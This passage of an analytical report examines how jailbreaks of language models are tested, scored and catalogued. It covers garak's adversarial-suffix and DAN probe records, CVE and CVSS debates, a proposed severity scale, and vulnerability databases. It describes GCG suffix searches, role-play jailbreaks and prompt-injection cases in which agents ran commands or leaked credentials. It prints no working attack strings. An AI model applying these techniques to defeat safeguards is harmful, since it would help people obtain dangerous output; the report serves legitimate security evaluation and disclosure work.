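A model that the attack defeats 5% of the time would still get a perfect score in about a quarter of such tests. If the attack succeeded 20% of the time, a perfect score would be very unlikely.

Statisticians usually summarise such a result with an upper bound. The one-sided 95% bound is the success rate at which a perfect score would occur only 5% of the time:

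$$(1-p)^{26}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/26}\approx 0.109$$

R0617 would therefore rule out a success rate above about 11% at this level of confidence, which is a much weaker result than the score of 100 suggests. A tester would need about 300 independent attempts with no successes to bring the bound below 1%.

### Why the real bound is weaker

The attempts aren't independent, because each suffix appears twice and each request appears 13 times. If each suffix works on either both requests or neither, the test amounts to 13 independent trials, and the bound rises to 21%. The result might instead depend only on the request, because the model recognises these two requests well enough to refuse them whatever comes next. In that case there are only two trials and the bound is 78%, which rules out very little.

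The truth is probably between these extremes, so 11% is the most favourable reading. The requests in the second case are plainly harmful, and developers are likely to train models to refuse requests of this kind. A request with more ambiguous wording might give a different result. Two requests also can't show how the guardrail behaves across the many subjects it has to cover.

All four tests used the same 26 prompts, so combining their records adds models but no new suffixes or requests. The combined total is 104 passes out of 104, for which the same formula would give a bound of about 3%. That figure would describe an average over the four models, and a user normally runs only one.

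Detector errors weaken the bound further. If the detector recognised only 80% of successful jailbreaks, the 11% bound would rise to about 14%, even if the attempts were independent.

garak can calculate confidence intervals itself, but only for samples of at least 30. With 26 attempts, the suffix probe falls just short. Its usual method, the bootstrap, wouldn't help much anyway. The bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results to see how much the score varies. Every sample drawn from 26 passes contains 26 passes, so the interval would shrink to a single point unless the calculation also allowed for detector errors. An interval from 100% to 100% would look like certainty when the real problem is a lack of data.

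### One answer per prompt

A model can refuse a prompt once and comply with the same prompt later, because the software that runs it usually picks each token partly at random. garak allows for repeated attempts with a measure called hit@k, the probability that at least one of *k* answers to a prompt is a hit. If a prompt received *n* answers and *c* of them were hits, the usual estimate is

$$\text{hit@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

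which garak then averages over all prompts. If one of five answers is a hit, hit@1 is 20%, hit@2 is 40% and hit@5 is 100%. garak's documentation argues that the overall success rate understates the risk, because a jailbreak that works one time in five is still a working jailbreak.

With one answer per prompt, *k* can only be 1. If one of the 26 prompts worked on LFM2 a fifth of the time, the test would have had an 80% chance of missing it. Someone who tried the same prompt ten times would have an almost 90% chance of succeeding at least once. The suffix records therefore don't show how often persistent attackers would succeed, though a universal suffix is most useful to them.

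### Stored strings and fresh searches

The statistics above concern the 13 stored suffixes and others like them. An attacker who has downloaded a model can search for a new suffix.

garak sends the same stored strings to every model it tests. At best, they were made on one or a few of the models that AVID lists, and more probably on none of them, since garak's suffix probes were already in use by May 2025. The test therefore measures transfer, which is often poor. A perfect score against stored strings would have been an unreliable guide to the resistance of Llama 3, for example, which Huang and colleagues jailbroke far more often with a direct search.

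garak does include a probe that runs a new GCG search, but it is off by default, while the stored version is on. The choice makes sense for a general-purpose scanner, because a search takes far more computation and needs gradients, which a hosted service that returns only text doesn't supply. A scan through Together AI could replay old suffixes, but it couldn't run GCG on LFM2.

Both kinds of test exist for gpt-oss-20b. R0361 covers the stored strings, and in 2025 Tan and colleagues ran a new search with access to the weights, which had a low success rate. Their result is better evidence of what an attacker with the weights could do, although their searches were short. No AVID suffix record contains such a search.

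The stored strings are also public, so a developer can train a model against them and a hosting company can block them, as with public test requests. Nothing suggests that Liquid AI or Together AI did this, but a passing result doesn't rule it out.

### The same models on other probes

The same detector gave much worse scores on other probes, several of them based on DAN. DAN ("Do Anything Now") is a family of readable jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character without rules. AVID-2026-R0290, R0291 and R0292 cover gpt-oss-20b, R0458 and R0463 cover Gemma 3n, and R0645 covers rnj-1.

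The table gives the detector's results. The last column is the average pass rate, in per cent, of the models garak used for comparison in May 2025.

| Record | Model | Probe | Passed | Share passed (%) | Average in May 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0291 | gpt-oss-20b | dan.AutoDANCached | 0 of 3 | 0.0 | 67 |
| R0292 | gpt-oss-20b | dan.DanInTheWild | 100 of 256 | 39.1 | 38 |
| R0290 | gpt-oss-20b | dan.Ablation_Dan_11_0 | 67 of 127 | 52.8 | 39 |
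| R0458 | Gemma 3n | dan.Ablation_Dan_11_0 | 27 of 127 | 21.3 | 39 |
| R0645 | rnj-1 | dan.Ablation_Dan_11_0 | 45 of 127 | 35.4 | 39 |
| R0463 | Gemma 3n | dra.DRA | 5 of 60 | 8.3 | – |

Gemma 3n and rnj-1 both passed every suffix attempt, but each passed well under half of the attempts with variants of a DAN prompt. On dra.DRA, which disguises harmful text and has the model reconstruct it, Gemma 3n passed only 5 of 60 attempts. Its perfect suffix score doesn't extend to jailbreaks in general. These failures also show that the detector doesn't pass everything.

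The most extreme result in the table, 0 of 3 for gpt-oss-20b, comes from the smallest sample. By the same calculation as before, a model with a true pass rate of up to 63% would fail three independent attempts in a row at least 5% of the time. The 256 attempts in R0292 are much better evidence that the model often doesn't refuse readable jailbreaks, although its result there is almost exactly average among the models in garak's comparison.

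An average like this makes a score much easier to interpret. garak's own reports include a relative score, which measures how many standard deviations a model is above or below the average of other recently tested systems. The AVID records give only the absolute score, so R0617 doesn't show whether 100 is unusual for the suffix probe, though the other three perfect scores suggest it isn't.

### When two detectors disagree

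The DAN records also show how much the results depend on the detector. garak scored the same answers with a second detector, dan.DAN, which appears to look for signs that the model has adopted the DAN character. On gpt-oss-20b, dan.DAN passed all 3 answers in R0291, where the refusal detector passed none, and all 127 in R0290, where the refusal detector passed 67.

The two results can both be right, because an answer that neither refuses nor adopts the character passes one test and fails the other. The refusal detector counts any answer without a clear refusal as a hit, even if the answer is harmless, so the zero in R0291 doesn't prove that gpt-oss-20b gave three harmful answers. The perfect score from dan.DAN doesn't show that the model did well either, since every model in garak's comparison got one from that detector on that probe.

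On Gemma 3n and rnj-1, the detectors' results differed in the opposite direction. The dan.DAN detector passed none of the 127 answers from either model, but the refusal detector passed 27 and 45 respectively. Those answers must therefore have contained both a stock refusal and signs of the DAN character. This may be because DAN prompts often ask for two replies, an ordinary one and one in character. A model could refuse in the first and comply in the second, and the refusal detector would record a pass.

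The suffix prompts contain no instruction to give two replies, so this problem is less likely to affect R0617. But R0617 has only one detector, and a second could have revealed any answers in which the model first refused and then complied.

### How to use such a record

R0617 describes a test, reported on 16 March 2026, in which garak found refusal phrases in all 26 of LFM2-24B-A2B's answers to two harmful requests, each tried with 13 known suffixes. The safest reading is the narrowest one, that someone who copies those suffixes from garak and pastes them into the same service will probably get a refusal. This is useful to know because copying a public suffix takes no skill and is the first thing an unsophisticated attacker might try.

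This probe is best understood as a quick check for an old and well-known problem, and a failure would be more informative than a pass. One confirmed successful attack would show that an already public suffix works on the model, giving the host a specific problem to fix. A pass would not rule out that another suffix, another request or a second attempt would work.

A company that plans to run one of these models should repeat the probe on its own copy, because its system message, filters and fine-tuning may differ from Together AI's, and any of them can change the result. The company can also collect several answers to each prompt and read the important ones, which the published record doesn't allow. It should also look up the model's other AVID records, since Gemma 3n's worrying scores on readable jailbreaks outweigh its reassuring suffix score.

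To find out how well the model would resist an attacker who has the weights, the company would need to run a new search on the model itself. Repeating the stored probe can't replace that search, even if it returns 26 out of 26 every time.

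## Does a jailbreak count as a vulnerability?

AVID can publish a suffix test without deciding whether a working suffix is a vulnerability. It has paused its vulnerability entries because practitioners disagree about the term. The organisations that assign CVE identifiers, however, have to decide whether each reported problem qualifies as a vulnerability. Their rules for identifying vulnerabilities don't mention jailbreaks, and both OpenAI and NVIDIA have opposed including them.

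### What a CVE record assumes

The CVE Program authorises software companies, open-source projects and other organisations to assign identifiers, each within an agreed scope, which for a company is often its own products. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, for example by reading data they shouldn't see, altering data or the system's behaviour, or stopping the system from working. After a semicolon, the definition adds conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Much of the argument about jailbreaks is over whether that second part is enough by itself to make something a vulnerability.

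A CVE record must name at least one affected product, using details such as its supplier and versions, and give the type of flaw, a description and a public reference. It can't list only unaffected products, so AVID's R0617, in which the model passed every attempt, couldn't have a CVE counterpart.

CVE-2026-96893, a record in GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, shows how this works for ordinary software. GitLab found that a logged-in user of its software development platform could insert text into an AI agent's instructions and possibly make it run commands as other users. The record lists three ranges of affected versions and the release that fixes each one, so customers can check their own version and upgrade if necessary.

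### How a suffix attack fits

An open-weight model is easy to name as a product, since it has a supplier and everyone downloads the same files. But many people use it inside a larger product that has its own system message, filter or fine-tuning. *Snare* found that fine-tuning can stop a suffix from working, so a record that listed only the original model could cause false alarms about products built on it.

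Listing affected versions is harder. Under the CVE rules, products share an identifier if they share the vulnerable code and should otherwise get separate ones. Huang and colleagues found a suffix made on Mistral v0.1 that worked on every request to Vicuna. The two models have different weights, so this one suffix could lead to two CVE records.

It is also unclear how many records a single model should have. The rules recommend separate identifiers for flaws that a supplier can fix independently. A host can block each known suffix separately, which might justify one record per suffix, but a generator can write hundreds of suffixes in seconds. A single record for the model's general susceptibility would avoid creating hundreds of records, but it would resemble the record for almost any other model and give users little information.

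Reproducibility is a smaller problem. The rules call for reasonable evidence that a vulnerability exists, and anyone can rerun a stored suffix on downloaded weights. Results may vary between attempts, so a useful record would have to give the success rate and explain how the tester judged the answers. Some ordinary software flaws, such as those that depend on precise timing, are also hard to trigger reliably.

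The CVE rules recommend assigning an identifier whether or not a fix exists. People who run vulnerable software are usually the ones at risk, so they have a reason to update, but someone who downloads an open-weight model to misuse it has no reason to replace it with a safer version. A CVE record could help a company that hosts the model for others, but it wouldn't prevent misuse of private copies.

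Under the same rules, well-documented changes by an authorised user normally aren't vulnerabilities. Someone who runs the weights privately and prefills the model's reply, or retrains the model, is arguably making that kind of change. The best candidate for a CVE record is therefore a suffix that works on a copy someone else runs.

The most difficult requirement is harm to security. A model that explains how to make a weapon may endanger other people, but its answer doesn't expose the host's data or damage the host's systems. This kind of jailbreak qualifies as a vulnerability only if the model's refusal counts as a security policy.

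The supplier's promises could help settle this. Under the rules, evading a detector normally doesn't count as exploiting a vulnerability, but it can if the supplier explicitly claims that the product detects that pattern. By analogy, the case for giving a suffix an identifier would be stronger if the developer had advertised that the model resists such attacks. It would be weaker for gpt-oss, because OpenAI tells developers that they may need to add their own safeguards.

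### The case against identifiers for models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* divides most proposed CVEs for models into three groups. The first covers flaws in the software that loads or serves a model, such as a file format that lets malicious code run on loading, and these CVEs belong to the software. The second covers tampering with weights or data, which NVIDIA would mostly leave to supply-chain checks. The third covers statistical behaviour, including susceptibility to adversarial inputs, which NVIDIA doesn't consider a vulnerability under the CVE definition.

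NVIDIA then proposes two tests for any remaining case:

- Did the model fail at its intended inference function in a way that violates a security property?
- Is the problem specific enough to this model that an identifier would help users find and fix it?

NVIDIA answers no to both questions for almost all attacks on models. It argues that a jailbroken model is still applying its parameters as trained, and that the fault lies with the application that didn't detect or limit hostile queries.

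NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a website that passes them on unchecked. The database works as designed, so the flaw is in the website. NVIDIA makes one narrow exception for models deliberately poisoned during training, because the altered weights are a distinct object that an identifier could track.

Saying that a jailbroken model behaves as trained doesn't show that nothing went wrong, because any faulty program also runs the code its developers wrote. The comparison with a database is also imperfect, because developers train chat models to judge what a request is for, while a database isn't expected to judge the purpose of a permitted query.

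NVIDIA's second test is harder to pass. Some suffixes are clearly specific to one model, such as those that work on Llama 2 but not Llama 3. Hosts of Llama 2 could learn about a published suffix through an identifier, but blocking that suffix would leave the model open to others.

OpenAI (2025) took a similar position in its CVE assignment policy, published on 20 November 2025. OpenAI is the CVE authority for its own products, and its policy excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities", such as jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, and directs people who find them to other reporting channels. OpenAI still calls these problems "vulnerabilities", so it objects less to the term than to handling them through CVE.

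Under the policy, OpenAI will also generally assign identifiers for flaws in software it distributes, even if users have to act to fix them, but not for problems on its own servers. The exclusion of jailbreaks rules out suffix attacks even on gpt-oss, where a flaw might otherwise qualify because OpenAI distributes the model for others to run.

Under the CVE rules, however, a supplier's decision isn't always final. If the flaw is already public and the supplier has announced that it won't assign an identifier, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If the Root decides that one does, it must direct another authority to assign the identifier. The rules forbid authorities to base their decision solely on a product's use of AI, and recommend assigning an identifier if the answer is still unclear after a reasonable effort. Someone with a published suffix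 for gpt-oss could therefore ask for a ruling, although the Root might still find that the model's refusals aren't a security policy.

### The case for treating jailbreaks as vulnerabilities

Some people who want to treat jailbreaks like software flaws care more about the disclosure process than about CVE identifiers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026), Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, propose an independent clearinghouse that would take in reports, grade their severity and notify every affected developer. They argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, so it makes sense to report jailbreaks the way researchers report software flaws.

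Google, however, considers disclosure programmes the wrong solution because fixing such problems takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples.

A recent case supports their reply, at least for hosted models. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic then trained an improved filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. A company that hosts an open-weight model could train a similar filter.

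The security company Zafran argues more directly for identifiers, saying that AI problems take longer to fix after discovery because they lack CVE-like names. A shared name would at least let a host, a researcher and a developer confirm that they were discussing the same attack. The benefit is clearest for a published universal suffix, which is a fixed string, and less clear for a readable jailbreak that people constantly reword.

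Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, make the broadest case for inclusion. Their report for RAND, a US research organisation, examines the parts of a generative AI system, from training data and tokenisation to the interface, and identifies 31 classes of vulnerability. Most differ fundamentally from ordinary software flaws. They often come from the data, the architecture or the training objective rather than a coding error, and they can persist from one model version to the next.

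Many of these weaknesses can be only partly patched, so Alhajjar and colleagues recommend managing them as structural risks, through monitoring and limits on what a system can do. They rate weaknesses in training data as the greatest overall risk. User-facing interfaces, where a suffix would enter, are another major point of exposure. Alhajjar and colleagues want global standards to include AI-specific vulnerabilities and call for clear criteria for cataloguing them.

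NVIDIA and RAND largely agree about the technical facts. Both trace many of these problems to the way machine learning works, and both doubt that a conventional patch can remove them. NVIDIA concludes that they don't belong in a list of discrete, fixable flaws, while RAND wants standards that can accommodate them. The two disagree mostly about what a catalogue is for. Most suffix attacks don't belong in a catalogue used only to decide what to patch, but they could be included in one also used to identify which risks people are accepting.

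Resilient Cyber reports that Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every adversarial prompt. If so, knowing that a model can be jailbroken does little to distinguish it from other models. The effort a jailbreak takes and its consequences can still differ greatly between models, and a catalogue could record both.

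### CWE-1427 and the boundary with prompt injection

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) classifies the kinds of mistake that cause the individual flaws listed in CVE records. MITRE, the US nonprofit that maintains the CWE, added a class for prompt injection, *CWE-1427*, in November 2024. It covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish user input from the developer's instructions. MITRE considers it a form of command injection, in which a program treats data as a command.

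MITRE illustrates the class with an application that explains the difference between two CWE entries. The user types two identifiers, and the application inserts them into a fixed question for a language model. An attacker adds an order to ignore all earlier instructions and write a poem about parrots in the style of a pirate. The developer can prevent this by accepting only text in the form of a CWE identifier.

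The same confusion occurs when an email assistant obeys an instruction in a stranger's message. The developer could mark the message more clearly as untrusted or limit what the assistant can do after reading it.

A user who adds a suffix to their own request doesn't rely on that confusion. The chat template correctly labels the whole message as the user's, and the model can identify it as such and still comply. garak's suffix probe doesn't include a system message, so there are no developer directives for the model to confuse with the user's text. The suffix defeats a refusal the model learned in training, rather than exploiting an application's failure to separate developer directives from user text.

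Some jailbreaks are closer to the definition. If a developer's system message forbids a subject and a suffix makes the model discuss it anyway, the user's text has overridden the developer's instruction. Even then, the model may have correctly distinguished the developer's text from the user's.

MITRE supports this distinction in its usage notes for CWE-1427, where it warns that a jailbreak may have a different root weakness. It gives the same warning about prompts built from third-party sources that the product shouldn't have trusted, as can happen with an injected document. CWE-1427 therefore fits the email example better than the suffix, but it isn't automatically the right label for either.

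In October 2026 GCVE, a public vulnerability database, listed 19 CVE records that use CWE-1427. Besides the GitLab flaw, they include one in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools that could let an attacker's prompt bypass human approval of code before it runs. In MoviePilot, text on a web page could make an AI agent run commands on the host computer. In Context7, a tool that supplies documentation to coding agents, an attacker could poison the custom instructions and have those agents steal credentials. All four records list the affected product as a range of versions of an application or tool, not as a language model. NVIDIA thinks CVE identifiers belong at roughly this level.

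### The CVE Program's position in 2026

The CVE Program has been trying to agree on guidance for AI. Its AI Working Group asked members which problems deserved an identifier, and the *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) from January describe the results as "surprisingly mixed". By October the group had drafted a playbook covering prompt injection and bugs in how software loads models. The *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) from that month record the group's view that most problems arise in applications rather than in models. This view allows for exceptions but is closer to NVIDIA's position than to RAND's.

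On 30 July 2026 the CVE Program (2026) held a public forum on the use of AI to find flaws in ordinary software. More than 700 people from 70 countries had registered. Participants described a surge in reports, many of them duplicates or false alarms, and a shortage of people to check the reports and fix the flaws. The notes mention prompt attacks only in a list of new risks that some participants raised. Participants reached no clear consensus on the scope of broader changes to the programme.

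The same distinction applies to the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a six-month trial for leading AI companies. The pilot would let them assign identifiers to flaws their systems find in other suppliers' software, under conditions that include reproducible evidence and human checks. An AI company could therefore add many records to the CVE list without adding any for jailbreaks of its own models.

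Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security told the forum that CVE exists to solve a naming problem, and that only a small share of its records require urgent action. His description suggests a modest case for including jailbreaks. On that view, an identifier for a suffix attack wouldn't imply that the attack was serious, and its severity would need a separate score.

### What CVSS measures

The usual score for software flaws is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Its base score combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much damage it does to confidentiality, integrity and availability. In version 3.1, for a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, the two parts are

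$$I=6.42\,[1-(1-c)(1-i)(1-a)]$$

$$E=8.22\times v\times k\times p\times u$$

The letters $c$, $i$ and $a$ measure harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no harm, 0.22 for low harm and 0.56 for high harm. The other four letters describe how the attacker reaches the system, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether another person has to act. The score is $I+E$, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. If $I$ is 0, the score is 0.

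The GitLab flaw does high harm to confidentiality and integrity and none to availability, so $I$ is 5.18. The attack is simple and works over a network, but the attacker needs an account and some action by another person, so $E$ is 2.07. Their sum rounds up to 7.3, the score in the CVE record.

Suppose someone pastes a known suffix into a public chatbot and gets a forbidden answer. The attack is simple, works over a network, and needs no special privileges or help, so $E$ is 3.89. No data leaks and the service keeps running, so the score depends on whether a forbidden answer counts as damage to the system's integrity.

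| Rated harm to integrity | CVSS 3.1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0 |
| Low | 5.3 |
| High | 7.5 |

The same attack could therefore score anything from harmless to highly severe, depending on a judgement that CVSS wasn't designed for. The formula also leaves out what the model revealed, so a recipe for a weapon and a rude joke would get the same score if the scorer rated the harm to integrity the same way. It doesn't measure how many requests the suffix works on or how often it succeeds.

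Version 4.0 adds an optional field for human safety that doesn't change the score. Scores can vary between versions even for ordinary software. For example, the flaw in Amazon's Strands tools scored 8.1 under version 3.1 and 9.2 under version 4.0.

CVSS also leaves out much of the context in which a flaw occurs. Resilient Cyber points out that jailbreaking a customer-service chatbot is very different from jailbreaking a model that can operate a company's production systems, even if the technique is the same. Organisations have to add that context themselves, and experience with CVSS suggests that most won't.

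### Scores made for jailbreaks

A common scale might be useful in disputes like the one over the Fable 5 jailbreak, where the two sides had no agreed way to describe how serious the jailbreak was. The US government imposed export controls on the model in June 2026, and Anthropic suspended access worldwide. But the security researcher Alex Stamos, who had spoken with technical staff involved, said the findings didn't appear unique to Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

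When it restored access, Anthropic proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The early draft covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on the sum of four scores:

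- Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have.
- Breadth measures how many kinds of target or task it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation measures how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 and the scoring stops. Otherwise the sum sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it, for example, if the developer can't quickly fix the problem.

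Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0, even though the model's behaviour would be essentially the same, because every scanner can already detect the flaw.

Under this rule, a jailbreak of an open-weight model could be rated CJS-0 even if the model's answers were dangerous. A published universal suffix would score high for ease of use and ease of discovery, and also for breadth if it worked on many kinds of cyberattack. But anyone with the weights can also remove the guardrail by fine-tuning the model. If assessors count a retrained copy among the tools attackers already have, the suffix adds little or nothing and could get that rating. If they don't, the lack of any fix for downloaded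 copies would be a reason to raise the level. The draft doesn't specify which baseline to use.

Resilient Cyber warns that people will find it hard to trust a scale run by the companies whose models it measures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS draft, but they want developers to publish detailed grading criteria and, ideally, let independent experts hear appeals. They also want similar scales for other dangerous subjects, such as biological and chemical weapons.

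Resilient Cyber would prefer to bring the work under an industry body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security. OWASP is already developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which had reached version 0.8 by mid-2026. AIVSS covers AI vulnerabilities in general and focuses first on the risks of AI agents, so it could take more account of what a compromised system can do. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of the AIVSS project and acknowledges a bias in its favour.

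## Which other collections track these attacks, and do reports lead to repairs?

Several public collections besides AVID cover adversarial suffixes, but their totals aren't comparable because one record may stand for a type of attack, a research paper, a submitted jailbreak or a harm that reached the news. Few records show whether anyone has fixed the problem, and nobody can fix every copy of an open-weight model.

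### What one record stands for

MITRE, the nonprofit that maintains the CWE, also runs ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. In September 2025, ATLAS contained 66 techniques and 33 case studies (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). The 2026.07 release of *ATLAS* groups the techniques under 16 tactics, or attackers' goals, such as gaining access to a model or avoiding detection.

MITRE's ATLAS treats jailbreaking a language model as one technique, *LLM Jailbreak*. The entry lists nine common strategies for writing a jailbreak by hand. Its only coverage of GCG is a clause on methods that optimise a string of tokens, which cites Zou and colleagues. The technique also includes fine-tuning a model so that it stops refusing. A security team can use ATLAS as a reminder to consider jailbreaks, but not to find out which suffixes work on which models.

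ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, and the next grade is "demonstrated". PromptRiskDB's *LLM Jailbreak*, a copy of the ATLAS entry on another site, lists jailbreaking as "demonstrated". That grade covers jailbreaking as a whole. All four case studies on the page are research exercises involving prompt injection, and none of the summaries mentions a suffix, so the grade is not evidence that attackers use suffixes.

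Promptfoo, a company that makes security tests for AI applications, keeps the *Language Model Security Database*, in which each entry summarises a published study. JailbreakBench stores the attack prompts themselves so that other researchers can replay them.

0DIN, Mozilla's 0Day Investigative Network, pays people who find security flaws in generative AI. Its records come from their submissions, and some also appear in AVID. AVID (2026) lists a readable jailbreak called Incremental Table Completion as AVID-2026-R0061, with 0DIN's test scores for seven models. Adding the two collections together would count this jailbreak twice. R0061 also covers all seven models in one report, whereas a garak scan of a single model can produce 88 reports.

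The AI Incident Database collects harms and failures that journalists, users and researchers submit. For *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) extracted 1,130 incidents up to December 2024 and linked about 320 to AI companies they were studying. Of the linked incidents, 26% involved discrimination and toxic content, and 25% involved failures and limitations of AI systems. The database relies heavily on media reports, so it favours newsworthy harms. If someone uses a suffix and nobody else sees the answer, the attack is unlikely to appear there, even if it contributes to harm later.

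| Collection | What one record describes | How a suffix attack appears | What a higher total means |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | A technique | As part of the jailbreak technique | More kinds of attack |
| Promptfoo's database | A research finding | As one entry per study | More published research |
| 0DIN | A submitted flaw | Only if someone submits it | More accepted submissions |
| JailbreakBench | A stored attack prompt | As the string itself | More prompts to replay |
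| AI Incident Database | A reported harm or failure | Only if it leads to a reported incident | More publicised incidents |
| AVID | A reported case or test | Mostly as one garak probe on one model | More tests and reported flaws |

### One attack under many names

Promptfoo's database had 985 findings on 9 September 2026, up from 959 seven weeks earlier. Promptfoo gives each finding its own identifier and warns that it is not an official CVE identifier. A person reviews each new paper before its entry appears, but Promptfoo doesn't repeat the experiments. According to its notice, measurements come from the research "unless independent verification is stated". The current suffix entries are marked as having no documented independent reproduction, and they have no severity ratings.

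The entry for the original GCG paper is *Universal Adversarial LLM Jailbreak* (2023). Later versions of GCG have separate entries, including *Faster GCG LLM Jailbreak* (2024) and one on index gradients. The suffix generators AmpleGCG and AmpleGCG-Plus are listed as *Amplified Adversarial Suffix Generation* and *Gibberish-Suffix LLM Jailbreak*. Tan and colleagues' tests on three models are listed as *GCG Code Reasoning Exploit*, and a search that uses a different kind of gradient step is listed as *Universal Transferable LLM Jailbreak*.

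Two more entries share the title *Adversarial Suffix Jailbreak*. One describes GASP, a method that generates suffixes with only black-box access. The other is based on Khachaturov and Mullins' paper about the filter that cuts suffixes out of prompts. They tested this defence against suffixes from existing methods and didn't report a new attack, but the entry still presents suffix attacks as a vulnerability and recommends the filter as the remedy.

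That makes at least nine entries for what is largely one weakness. The papers differ in search speed, the models tested and how well the suffixes transfer. These differences matter to researchers, but counting each entry as a separate flaw would greatly overestimate how many problems a developer has to fix.

Promptfoo's database as a whole also includes entries that aren't attacks. Its front page includes a study of models that refuse harmless requests too often and a method for keeping users' data apart on shared processors. One of its 228 entries for attacks that use details of a model's implementation is about a tool that screens downloaded model components for backdoors, so neither 985 nor 228 is a count of ways to attack a model.

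Searching Promptfoo's collection is also unreliable. In a 2025 copy, the entry for the original paper contains neither "GCG" nor "Greedy Coordinate Gradient". Unless Promptfoo has since rewritten it, a search for "GCG" will find several later attacks based on the original but miss the original itself. A search for "suffix" finds more of the relevant entries, but also one on a different attack, which hides tokens in a prompt's worked examples to make the model answer a harmless question wrongly.

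Even the list of affected models can be confusing. The entry based on the defence paper lists GPT-4.1-mini and Vicuna as affected but not as evaluated in the paper, and GPT-4o and Llama 2 as evaluated but not as affected. Anyone checking whether a particular model is vulnerable has to read the paper.

Errors can also spread between collections. The security company Mend.io published *MAI-2024-0047* (2026), which closely matches Promptfoo's entry on index gradients but has a different identifier. Both records list GCG's inefficient search as the cause of the vulnerability, but that inefficiency is a shortcoming of the older attack, which the paper made faster. Two of Mend.io's four "mitigation steps" are advice on speeding up the search, which would help an attacker.

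Mend.io also gives severity scores, which Promptfoo doesn't. Mend.io scores the flaw 4.0 under CVSS version 3, 6.3 under CVSS version 4 and 3.8 under AIVSS. The CVSS scores depend on its judgement that a jailbreak's harm to integrity is low.

OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). This gives Promptfoo's database an owner with a direct interest in its contents, since many entries describe attacks on OpenAI's models. The database also lists jailbreaks as vulnerabilities, while OpenAI's own CVE policy excludes them. There is no sign that the purchase has changed any entry, but it is relevant when comparing developers.

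### Should collections publish the strings?

A collection can describe an attack in general terms or publish its exact text. JailbreakBench and garak store attack strings. Promptfoo prints some examples and links to others, including a public set of 419,429 suffixes from the AmpleGCG project.

Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* announces the release of 0DIN's scanner as free software and names six techniques from its bounty programme for the first time. Mozilla wants organisations to learn about their weaknesses before attackers do.

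Exact strings also make research easier to check and build on. Ubicloud could replay old GCG suffixes on the large models of 2026 because JailbreakBench had kept the suffixes. Khachaturov and Mullins trained their defensive filter on AmpleGCG's public suffixes, which could also help attackers.

Attackers can use the same material. ATLAS lists searching for published vulnerability research as an attack technique, again graded "demonstrated". MITRE expects attackers who have chosen a target to look for earlier work on that class of model, including ready-made implementations. The entry describes how attackers behave and isn't an argument for secrecy.

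Struppek and colleagues, who reused a public jailbreak in their DeepSeek tests, warn that once someone shares a fixed jailbreak for an open-weight model, people with little skill can misuse it indefinitely.

Their organisation, FAR.AI, nevertheless discloses such flaws. It reports a flaw to the developer if the developer can patch it, and shares unpatched or unpatchable flaws with the wider community. Secrecy gives a developer time to prepare a fix, so it achieves less when no fix is coming. FAR.AI can still limit the risk by describing an attack without printing its working text, as it did for the jailbreaks in its public summary of the DeepSeek tests.

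Old suffixes are less useful to both attackers and defenders. Promptfoo's manual page *Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG)* reports that only about 2% of generated suffixes work on models like GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it recommends GCG for dedicated research rather than routine testing. Zou et al. and Huang et al. reported much higher transfer rates, but for selected suffixes. Attackers can also select suffixes, and at a 2% success rate, a set of 400,000 would contain about 8,000 that worked.

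The case for publishing seems stronger for strings that are several years old than for a new universal suffix for a widely hosted model. Hosts can test and block the old strings, researchers can use them to reproduce results, and attackers have better methods available. Hosts could block a new suffix if they heard about it before it was published, and the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would give them that warning.

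### Where a finder can report a jailbreak

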